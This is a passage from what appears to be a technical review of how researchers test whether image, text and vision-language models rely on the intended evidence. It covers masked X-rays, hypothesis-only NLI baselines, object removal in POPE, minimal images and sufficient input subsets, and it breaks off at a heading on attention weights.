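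Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that networks could recognise the disease in chest X-rays with accuracies of 92% to 98%. In most of this work, all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and the other images from different ones, so a network could score well by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easy that would be by putting a black square over the middle of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and training AlexNet to identify which of four collections the image came from. With the largest square, its AUC for distinguishing any two collections was between 0.93 and 0.999. Evening out the contrast and trimming the images made the collections barely harder to tell apart.

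They then trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, with the lungs still hidden, and tested it on healthy and pneumonia images from a collection it had not trained on. Without the lungs, a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5. The results were 0.62 to 0.68 for two of the collections, and 0.36 to 0.42 for the third, a set of children's X-rays. Most of the network's apparent skill had come from recognising collections it had trained on. This is strong evidence against the way the earlier teams tested their networks. It doesn't show that any particular published network ignored the lungs. Testing that would require blacking out the lungs in that network's input.

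Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, combined the two approaches. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from one collection, with labels for five conditions, and made five versions of each:

- the whole image;
- the image without the lungs, using their exact outline;
- the image without a rectangle around the lungs;
- the lungs alone, within their exact outline;
- the rectangle alone.

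They trained networks on each version and tested each network on all five. Networks trained and tested without the rectangle reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Simple models given only the patient's birth year and sex, and the direction of the X-ray, scored 0.60 to 0.77, lower than the networks on each condition. So the margins of the image contain information beyond those three facts.

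For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole images also did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. For three of the conditions, their performance on the lungs alone was close to chance or below it. Because this test used networks that were already trained, it is direct evidence that they relied on something outside the lungs.

But some legitimate evidence of disease lies outside the lungs. Removing the lungs along their exact outline leaves the heart visible, and one of the five conditions is an enlarged heart. Fluid around the lungs can also show beyond the outline. Some of the difference in accuracy may also arise because images of the lungs alone were more unusual inputs. The network's internal features for masked and whole images had a similarity of 0.90 when the lungs were missing and 0.76 when only the lungs remained. Still, the result is hard to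 explain by visible signs of disease alone. A radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 instances of the conditions in images with the lungs or the rectangle removed, and one of these was an enlarged heart.

Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for glaucoma. The signs of glaucoma are in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, and networks trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. When the team made the visible area slightly larger in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. Although the network had seemed to rely on the right region, it was using the size of the disc, which doctors don't treat as a sign of glaucoma on its own.

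A pattern found only in one hospital's images should stop helping a network on images from another. The networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on images without the lungs or disc scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on outside collections, which is consistent with this. But networks trained on whole images also fell, to between 0.56 and 0.72, and networks trained on the lungs or disc alone scored only 0.53 to 0.60, so poor transfer doesn't by itself show that a network relied on shortcuts. Good transfer doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The networks trained on skin images with the lesion removed still did better than guessing on a second collection, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the two collections share the same flaws.

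### Labelling sentence pairs from one sentence

Researchers working on text made a similar discovery in 2018. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label, because a hypothesis such as "a man is sleeping" may be true given one photograph's caption and false given another.

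Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. A model that receives only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline.

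The clues came from how people had written the sentences. Paid workers read a premise and made up one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. For a contradiction they often wrote "nobody" or "sleeping", or put a cat in a picture of a dog. For entailment they used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses were longer, because the easiest way to write one was to add a detail or a reason. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how far a single word gives away the label. For a word $w$ and a label $l$,

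$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

where $\text{count}(w,l)$ is how often the word occurs in hypotheses with that label. If "sleeping" occurred in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them were contradictions, the value would be 0.8, compared with about 0.33 for a word that reveals nothing.

Poliak and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on ten collections, and on six of them the models beat always guessing the most common label. On one of the six, the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that received both sentences. On the other four collections, the models gave the most common label every time. Poliak and colleagues add that a hypothesis-only model may be using knowledge about the world, which is a more legitimate basis for an answer than a writer's habits. For example, a person can doubt that a dog is reading a newspaper without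 seeing the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that received both sentences. They divided the SNLI test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The evidence for this is indirect, since examples that lack a giveaway word may be harder in other ways. The score of 72.7% is also far above guessing.

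Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the trained model directly. They took examples likely to contain giveaways, kept the sentence with the giveaway, and rewrote the other sentence so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox in a green field, and the new one has her riding it across the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old label, which is now wrong.

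On 600 such examples, a model trained on both sentences was right at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% of the time for the other, neutral to entailment. The model had therefore learned to use both sentences, even though it could succeed fairly often on its training data with only one. This result covers only one model and two collections. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models trained on full inputs still rely on partial-input clues, depending on the task and the data.

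A poor score from a partial-input baseline is also easy to misread. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows why with a modified version of SNLI, in which each premise and each hypothesis has an added code word and the pair of code words determines the label. With A in the premise, for instance, B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither one alone helps predict the label. A model that receives both can label every example correctly without understanding English.

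Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. In one of these examples, the model saw only the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera". It correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. Feng and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the data, since a person would not think the word "camera" contradicts anything. A dataset can therefore pass a hypothesis-only test and still be easy to answer for the wrong reasons.

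### Vision-language models

A model that answers questions about pictures also receives two inputs, and it may be able to answer from the question alone. A common test is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. Vision-language models turn a photograph into image tokens, lists of numbers that each start out representing one patch of the photograph. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted tokens at random before the language part of the model received them. Deleting three-quarters of the tokens lowered two models' accuracy on POPE by only about 3%. Two other models were slightly more accurate with a quarter of the tokens missing.

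If a model still answers correctly after the object or the whole image is removed, the question may be answerable without the picture, in the way that many SNLI examples can be answered without the premise. The model may also be using a shortcut that works only on this test, or legitimate context, such as the kitchen around a missing kettle. Or the removed information may be repeated elsewhere in the input.

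The first explanation fails for POPE as a whole, because the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested scored between 0.50 and 0.57 with no image, and guessing gives about 0.50. Redundancy probably explains much of the result of deleting tokens. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the image encoder had mixed information from different patches before they deleted the tokens, so neighbouring tokens could still contain information from a deleted patch.

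Information from the image can also move into the text. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) left the image intact but lesioned the model by blocking its attention to the image tokens while it wrote its answer. Short, direct answers lost no accuracy, provided the model had been able to use the image while processing the question, but answers that reasoned step by step became less accurate. As Osaka and colleagues stress, finding no loss doesn't show that the model didn't use the image.

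Lan and colleagues therefore also damaged the photographs, before any mixing could occur. When they blacked out 75% of the picture, accuracy on POPE for the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 0.96 to 0.81. They consider this a small drop for so much damage. But guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The remaining quarter of a photograph can also still show part of the object or the kind of scene.

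Their more precise test used only photographs that contained the object the models were asked about. They blacked out the object's pixels or the whole box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of questions to which five of the models answered "yes, it is there".

| Model | Intact | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
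|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its silhouette, so many of the "yes" answers in that column may be sensible. Even when the whole box is blacked out, a black rectangle over a baseball player's hand probably hides a glove. Lan and colleagues count every "yes" as a failure, but "yes" is often the best guess when the evidence is hidden. A "yes" is harder to excuse in the replacement test, where the picture shows something else in the object's place, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B still said yes 63% of the time. The experiment has no control that removes a random region, so some of the fall in the two blackout columns may come from having a black patch anywhere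 in the image. All the models were fairly small, at 32 billion parameters or fewer.

An unchanged answer can hide a large loss of support for it. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

which is zero when the model favours neither answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the intact photograph and 0.60 once the object is hidden. It says yes both times, so its accuracy is the same, but the margin has fallen from 4.6 to 0.4. In the experiments, the margin dropped whenever the team hid or replaced the object, though on average it stayed well above its level with no image. The models had registered the loss, and a count of right answers missed much of it.

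When given "unknown" as a third option, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images that were three-quarters noise, but for only 5% of images that were three-quarters black. It never chose "unknown" when given no image.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured the change in support for every question separately. A program finds the region that a question asks about, and Zhang blurs it. If $P$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token for the intact image and $Q$ the distribution for the blurred one, the sensitivity score is

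$$\text{VSI} = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The score is zero if nothing changes. Zhang calls an example insensitive if it scores below 0.05. In the invented case above, where "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the score is about 0.46, so the measure detects the weakened support. Small changes near certainty score low. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 scores only 0.025 and counts as insensitive, although the probability of "no" has risen fivefold.

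Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of examples were insensitive to blurring the relevant region. In a check on 200 examples with one model, only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole image, compared with 41.5% for the relevant region. So the models use their images, but often not the part the question is about, or not that part alone. The models also tended to be insensitive to the same examples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, which suggests the cause lies partly in the images and questions.

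Zhang argues that the models detect the blur but fail to act on it. For 83 insensitive examples, a simple classifier reading the output of each model's image encoder could tell blurred from intact pictures 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of the same examples. Zhang concludes that the blur was strong enough. That doesn't follow, because a model could detect the blur and still recognise what is in the blurred region, just as a person can see that a photograph of a bus is out of focus and still recognise the bus.

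Whether insensitivity is a fault also depends on the benchmark. On POPE, one model got 10.5% wrong in the least sensitive fifth of examples and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. But on MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive examples wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

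## Showing people and models the same reduced inputs, from 2016

Most of the experiments in the previous section tested only models. The researchers assumed that a person could not name an object behind a black box or diagnose a disease from the edge of an X-ray, and few of them checked. Design C gives people and models the same damaged inputs, so it measures what people can do instead of assuming it. But researchers still have to choose what to remove, and parts chosen with people in mind may be a poor test of models, and vice versa.

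### The smallest recognisable crops

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They began with ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and searched each one as follows:

1. Make five slightly reduced versions of the picture by cropping it or lowering its resolution.
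2. Show each version to people who have not seen any other part of that picture. If at least half of them recognise the object, the version counts as recognisable.
3. Make five reduced versions of every recognisable one, and test those on new people.
4. Stop when a piece is recognisable but none of its five reduced versions is. That piece is a minimal image.

About 14,000 people took part online and together saw 3,553 different pieces. They could look for as long as they liked, and all the pieces appeared at the same size on the screen. The share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 57 percentage points between a minimal image and the least recognised of its five reduced versions.

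Minimal images are a way round redundancy. They contain nothing to spare, so a tiny crop shows which feature recognition depended on.

Ullman and colleagues then gave minimal images and their unrecognisable versions to five computer models, including a deep convolutional network. The models recognised the minimal images less well than people did, and their recognition did not drop as sharply on the unrecognisable versions. On the crops used for this comparison, the gap in recognition between the two kinds of image was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. The team concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked and that are "critical for recognition".

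The comparison was uneven because Ullman and colleagues searched thousands of image pieces for the points where human recognition collapses, then tested the models at those points. At least half of people recognise a minimal image and fewer than half recognise its reduced versions, so the selection guaranteed a positive gap between the two recognition rates for people but not for models. A model with equally sharp drops elsewhere in the picture would have appeared to have no gap.

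Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of people. They used BagNet-33, which can handle very small crops because it classifies an image from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. At each step, their program cropped the picture or lowered its resolution and kept the version to which the network gave the highest probability of the correct class. It stopped when that probability was below 0.5 for every smaller version. They then measured the gap in probability between the last version kept and the best of its reduced versions. This was more cautious than the measure Ullman and colleagues had used, which took the worst reduced version. On Ullman and colleagues' own pictures, the average gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

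The small gap that Ullman and colleagues found is therefore no longer evidence that models are insensitive to small changes in what is visible. People and the network can both recognise some small crops and fail suddenly when those crops shrink further, but the crops are different for each. Funke and colleagues also object to the word "critical". If a network that fails on crops chosen for people lacks something critical for recognition, then a person who fails on crops chosen for a network must lack something critical too, which is false.

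Their reply is also limited because it relies on a single network, BagNet-33, which was built to work from small patches. The network's gap is a change in its probability, while the human gap is a change in the share of people who succeed. Differences between people make the human drop more gradual, so the network's larger gap (0.99 against 0.71) doesn't show that it is more fragile than a person.

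An earlier study, *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019), used a different search to find crops and, unlike the work of Funke and colleagues, included a test of people on them. Srivastava and colleagues ran three networks on every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, looking for regions where moving the window by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, changed a network's answer from right to wrong or the reverse. They found such regions at every size. Even when the window covered 80% of the photograph's shorter side, almost one region in 50 was fragile in this way for ResNet. They then took 40 pairs of nearly identical crops and showed the two halves of each pair to separate groups of 20 people.

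| Whose recognition guided the search | Drop for people | Drop for models |
|---|---|---|
| People's (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| One network's (Funke and colleagues) | not measured | 0.99 |
| Several networks' (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.145 | 0.56 |

The three experiments measured the drop differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. But in both rows with figures for people and models, the drop is larger for the group the search was designed for. Testing only the crops found for one group would therefore make the other group look insensitive.

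A fairer comparison searches separately for the crops that people and networks need, then checks whether they coincide. Srivastava and colleagues did this for six of Ullman and colleagues' pictures, using crops of the same size. In every picture, the regions containing human minimal images and those containing the networks' fragile crops overlapped by less than 6% (the area they shared divided by the area they covered together). In a picture of an eagle, the human regions centred on the head and wing, while the network's were mostly background. The low overlap is better evidence of a difference in what people and these networks needed than the size of any gap is. However, it comes from only six pictures, and the networks' search tried every position, which the human search could not do. Later work, such as *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*,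 runs the search on networks alone to find how small a patch they can recognise.

People and models can still perform differently when they are tested under the same conditions. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can combine local details into a larger figure, three recent models and two volunteers answered the same 60 questions and were scored in the same way. The models recognised 18% to 30% of the hidden figures, and the volunteers recognised 67%. Because the test removes nothing from the images, it can't show which details the models or the volunteers used.

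### Reducing a question to a single word

Searches guided by a model's output can find fragments that make no sense to people. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) describe one such search, which they call input reduction. They score each word by how much the probability of the model's original answer drops when the word is removed, much as Li and colleagues did.

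The search removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of those that remain, and repeats as long as the model's answer stays the same. The team estimated importance from gradients for speed, and explored several promising removals at each step to find the shortest possible reduced input.

They applied this to three tasks in which the model receives two inputs, and shortened only one of them. They shortened the question but not the paragraph in reading comprehension (the SQuAD dataset), the hypothesis but not the premise in natural language inference (SNLI), and the question but not the picture in questions about photographs (VQA). On average, between 1.5 and 2.3 words of the shortened input remained. In one example, a model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same correct answer when the question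 was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

To test whether people could use the fragments, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of people answered from the original inputs and another from the reduced ones. The model's accuracy is 100% on both versions, because the reduction never changes its answer. The table's last column gives people's accuracy on fragments from a retrained model, described below.

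| Task | People, original input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (overlap with the right answer) | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| Inference, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Inference, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| Inference, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Questions about photographs | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

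Feng and colleagues describe the reduced inputs as nonsensical to people. That description fits the results for reading comprehension and entailment well, but people still identified most contradictions and lost less than three points on neutral pairs. Guessing habits may explain some of this. Someone who sees only the word "dancing" as a hypothesis may be reluctant to choose entailment, which would explain an entailment score below the 33% expected from random guessing.

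In a second test, people saw the original input and two shortened versions of it. One came from the search, and the other had the same number of words removed at random. People preferred the search's version between 42% and 62% of the time, so the words that were enough for the model seemed little better to them than a random selection.

The word "did" is enough for the model to give its answer, but the model may still use the rest of the question when it is there. The intact paragraph may make one answer likely whatever the question, and the full question may still override it. Another example gives stronger evidence that the model ignores part of the question. The paragraph says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, each practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The search removed "Broncos" first, and the model's answer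 and confidence stayed almost the same, although the question now had two possible answers. Only one word was missing, so the input was still fairly ordinary. One could test whether the model disregards the team's name by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" and checking whether the answer changes, much as Srikanth and Rudinger did for sentence pairs.

The team mainly blames overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being certain about complete questions and never teaches it to be uncertain about fragments. To test this, they trained the models further with an added goal of spreading probability as evenly as possible over the answers when given reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one percentage point. The average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" Reduced inputs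 in the other two tasks grew less, from 1.5 words to 2.2 and from 2.3 to 2.9. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

Two models that are equally accurate on ordinary questions can yield very different fragments. A fragment therefore reflects both what a model relies on in a normal question and how it responds to inputs unlike its training data. The training data probably affect the fragments too. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a model of a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time, which suggests that both had learned some of the same associations between single words and labels.

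The search also showed that a word's importance can change as other words are removed, so a ranking made on the intact text may not hold. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after the search had removed one supposedly unimportant word.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, gave the idea of an adequate fragment an exact definition. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the model's confidence in its decision and $\tau$ the level at which it makes that decision. Let $\mathbf{x}_S$ be the input with everything outside the set $S$ replaced by an average value. A sufficient input subset is a smallest set $S$ for which

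$$f(\mathbf{x}_S) \ge \tau$$

Checking every set of parts is infeasible for all but small inputs, so the team used an approximate search. It masks the part whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, and repeats this until every part is masked. It then restores the parts in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored parts form the first subset. The search then masks that subset and repeats the process on the remaining parts until they no longer support the decision.

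The search returns a collection of separate subsets, each enough by itself to produce the decision. Hiding all of them together always changes the decision, so the collection is necessary. This handles redundancy better than removing parts one at a time. If "superb" and "loved" were each enough to make the invented film review positive, the search would return them as two subsets. In a real beer review that a network had classified as positive about aroma, the search found three subsets.

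People had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the beer reviews. When Carter and colleagues kept only those sentences, the network's confidence often fell below the level needed for its decision. The network apparently based many decisions on other parts of the review.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) got a more striking result when they applied the same method to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They ranked the pixels of each photograph with the backward search, kept the top 5% (about 51 pixels, often scattered), and set the rest to zero. They gave the reduced photographs to the networks and showed 100 of them to four people.

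| | Whole images | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 5% of pixels, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% (from earlier work) | 19.2% | not tested |

Guessing would score 10%. Carter and colleagues suggest that people reached 19.2% by using clues such as blue sky, which makes an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely. People did better as more pixels became visible. The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the whole photographs, but the random-removal control shows that they could not classify an image from just any 5% of its pixels.

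On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average about 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels tended to lie near the edges of the image. They were mostly on the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in one of a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a class in regions where people see nothing meaningful. They argue that the patterns are real regularities in the collections, because new networks trained on the 5% subsets, with the true labels, were nearly as accurate as networks trained on whole images. Another possible explanation is that the new networks learned from the choice of pixels instead of from the photograph. The search chose pixels to support the first network's prediction, so the positions of the remaining pixels, for instance,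 may reveal that prediction. A new network that learned to use such clues would match the first network's accuracy, as the new networks did (92.49% against 92.52% for ResNet20).

The networks trained on whole images did poorly on one another's subsets. One ResNet18 classified its own with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. A fragment that works for only one of two nearly identical networks is little evidence of what either has learned about dogs or ships in general. The second network's score is also a useful comparison for the human score, since people did only slightly worse on these pixels.

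As with minimal images, the search was done for only one of the two groups, people or networks. Nobody looked for the 5% of pixels that would be most useful to people, who can recognise very small pieces of a picture when the pieces are chosen for them. The experiment shows that these networks can classify images from evidence that people cannot use, but it doesn't show how much the networks rely on that evidence when the whole image is present.

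Funke and colleagues show that a clue can be sufficient for a task without being the one a network uses. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones among distracting lines. It scored 99.95%, against 88% for people, who are thought to follow the line as a whole. BagNet-33, which processes only small patches of the image, came close to 90%, mainly by detecting the end of a short line, so this local clue was nearly enough for the task. When the team changed the distracting lines to hide the clue, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 evidently did not depend much on it.

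A network can also recognize one image from several different sets of its parts. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a grid of 49 patches. For each network, they searched for the smallest sets of patches that, with the rest blurred, kept at least 90% of its confidence on the whole image. They then removed patches from these sets one by one and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

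| Network | Adequate sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (older convolutional network) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

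Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network. A "disjunctive" network, such as ResNet50-C2, can recognise an object from any of several small sets of patches, but its confidence collapses when a set loses a few patches. A "compositional" network, such as Swin-T, adds up evidence from more patches and loses confidence gradually as patches are removed. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, and less to whether the network is a transformer.

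The exact counts depend on the search, which explores only the most promising combinations. Even so, a network with ten adequate sets has no single set to compare with a human map. If a study finds a set that leaves out the animal's face, another of the ten may include it. Jiang and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how many adequate sets a person has for the same photographs, or whether human recognition is closer to the disjunctive or the compositional pattern.

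### Testing people on human maps with ClickMe

Ullman and colleagues needed about 14,000 people to search ten pictures. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) mapped far more images through an online game called ClickMe. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with the name of its category and painted over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A network received only the painted parts, in patches roughly twice the size of the player's, and classified the object. The round ended when the correct category was among the network's top five, or after seven seconds, which happened 47% of the time. Faster rounds earned more points, and the best players won prizes. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs.

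The maps of animals nearly always emphasised the face, even for snakes, and those of vehicles emphasised the front, the wheels and the cockpit. The players had a network as their partner, so they might have learned to paint what helped the network instead of what a person would use. Linsley and colleagues compared the maps with those from an earlier game in which one person revealed an image to another. The two sets were strongly correlated, which makes a large bias of this kind unlikely.

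They also tested the maps on 120 volunteers, who were flashed 80 photographs and had about half a second to say whether each contained an animal. Half of them did. Each photograph showed only some of its most important pixels, with a scrambled pattern over the rest. The visible pixels were chosen using ClickMe maps for 60 of the volunteers and maps from Salicon, a dataset of where people moved a mouse while looking at pictures with no particular task, for the other 60.

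With the ClickMe maps, volunteers reached their best performance once 40% of the mapped area was visible, which was 6% of the image's pixels. With the Salicon maps, they reached it only when they could see the whole photograph. The regions that people paint when asked what identifies an object are therefore enough for a quick judgement, while regions that merely attract attention are less useful. Few other human evidence maps are supported by a test like this.

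This 6% contrasts with the 5% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where people scored 19.2%. A small share of an image can be enough for people when people choose it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since deciding whether an animal is present is much easier than choosing among ten classes, and the ClickMe regions were continuous areas of larger photographs. Linsley and colleagues also tested only whether the painted regions were sufficient, not whether people fail without them, and no models took part in the test. The team used the maps mainly for training, and reports that a network taught to attend to the painted regions became more accurate and used features more like those of people.

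### Hiding a third of a scene

The experiments so far chose the visible parts by searching or by asking people. In the masking experiment described earlier, Murlidaran and Eckstein avoided favouring people or models by using the same three masks for both. Half of their 200 images were everyday photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection. The other half were film frames that research assistants picked because understanding them requires reasoning about how people behave towards one another. Twenty people described the images under each mask. The nine models ranged from a 2017 captioning system to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, both from 2025.

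To compare two descriptions, the researchers used a language model to turn each into a vector representing its meaning, then measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. They compared people's descriptions of a masked image with the human description of the whole image that 50 other people had chosen as best, and each model's descriptions of the masked image with its own description of the whole image. They counted an error when the correlation between a model's three scores and people's scores was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people.

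One film frame shows people fleeing a burning town while a woman looks back. With the fire hidden, a person wrote about a woman looking to the right in a busy street, and Google's Gemini gave a similar description. The other two masks left the fire visible, and both the person and Gemini mentioned it each time. The 2017 system described the whole frame as a group of people sitting in front of a building, and with parts hidden it wrote about people in a room or a woman with a phone. When a model misunderstands the unmasked scene, how a mask changes its description shows little about which evidence it would use to understand the scene.

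The only kind of error still notable in the newest models was relying on different regions than people do. This error was more common for the film frames than for the everyday photographs. Its rate fell over the years on the film frames but was nearly the same for all nine models on the everyday photographs.

A correlation over three masks is a weak basis for any of these counts. It depends only on the pattern of the three scores, not on how much they differ, as two invented cases show.

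| Invented similarity scores | Left third hidden | Middle hidden | Right third hidden | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first image | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | |
| Model, first image | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| People, second image | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | |
| Model, second image | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

In the first image, hiding the left third clearly hurts both, and the correlation is high, as it should be. In the second, no mask makes a real difference to either, yet the correlation is the lowest possible.

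High correlations are also easy to get by luck. If the human and model scores were unrelated random numbers from the same bell curve, the chance of a correlation above $c$ would be

$$P(r > c) = \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

which is one in three for $c = 0.5$ and about one in seven for $c = 0.9$. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation from three pairs of scores is significant only if it is above 0.997 or below −0.997.

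The rule for counting errors has a similar problem. Correlations between unrelated sets of three scores have a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the correlations for people varied nearly that much, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the threshold would be −1 and no model could fall below it. Each person saw only one version of an image, so any human set of three scores must also combine scores from different people, which adds to the variation.

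Counting errors over many images reduces this noise, so the decline on film frames between 2017 and 2025 is more credible than the result for any single image. The flat error rate on everyday photographs could be largely noise. Hiding a third of a simple scene may barely change its description, as in the second invented case, and then the correlation depends on tiny differences unrelated to how good the model is.

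More masks per image would help, but they would require many more participants. Suppose the experiment used one mask for each of the 49 patches in Jiang and colleagues' grid. With 20 people per mask and nobody seeing the same image twice, it would need 980 people instead of 60.

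## Removing the most attended and the least attended parts, from 2019

The searches in the previous section ran a model many times to find which parts of a single input were enough for it. Attention weights looked like a cheaper way to rank the parts, because the model computes them anyway. An attention layer receives one vector (a list of numbers) $h_i$ for each word or image patch. It gives each vector a score $u_i$, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and passes on the weighted average $c$:

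$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. In the text classifiers that researchers studied first, the final layer receives only $c$. The effect of a weight on $c$ also depends on the vector it multiplies, so a weight of 0.6 on "superb" doesn't necessarily mean that the word supplies 60% of the evidence. If two words have nearly identical vectors, moving weight from one to the other leaves $c$ almost unchanged. Many papers still highlighted the words with the largest weights as an explanation of the model's answer. Even Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, who measured the importance of words by erasing them, called attention an important way to explain neural models.

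### The dispute over attention weights

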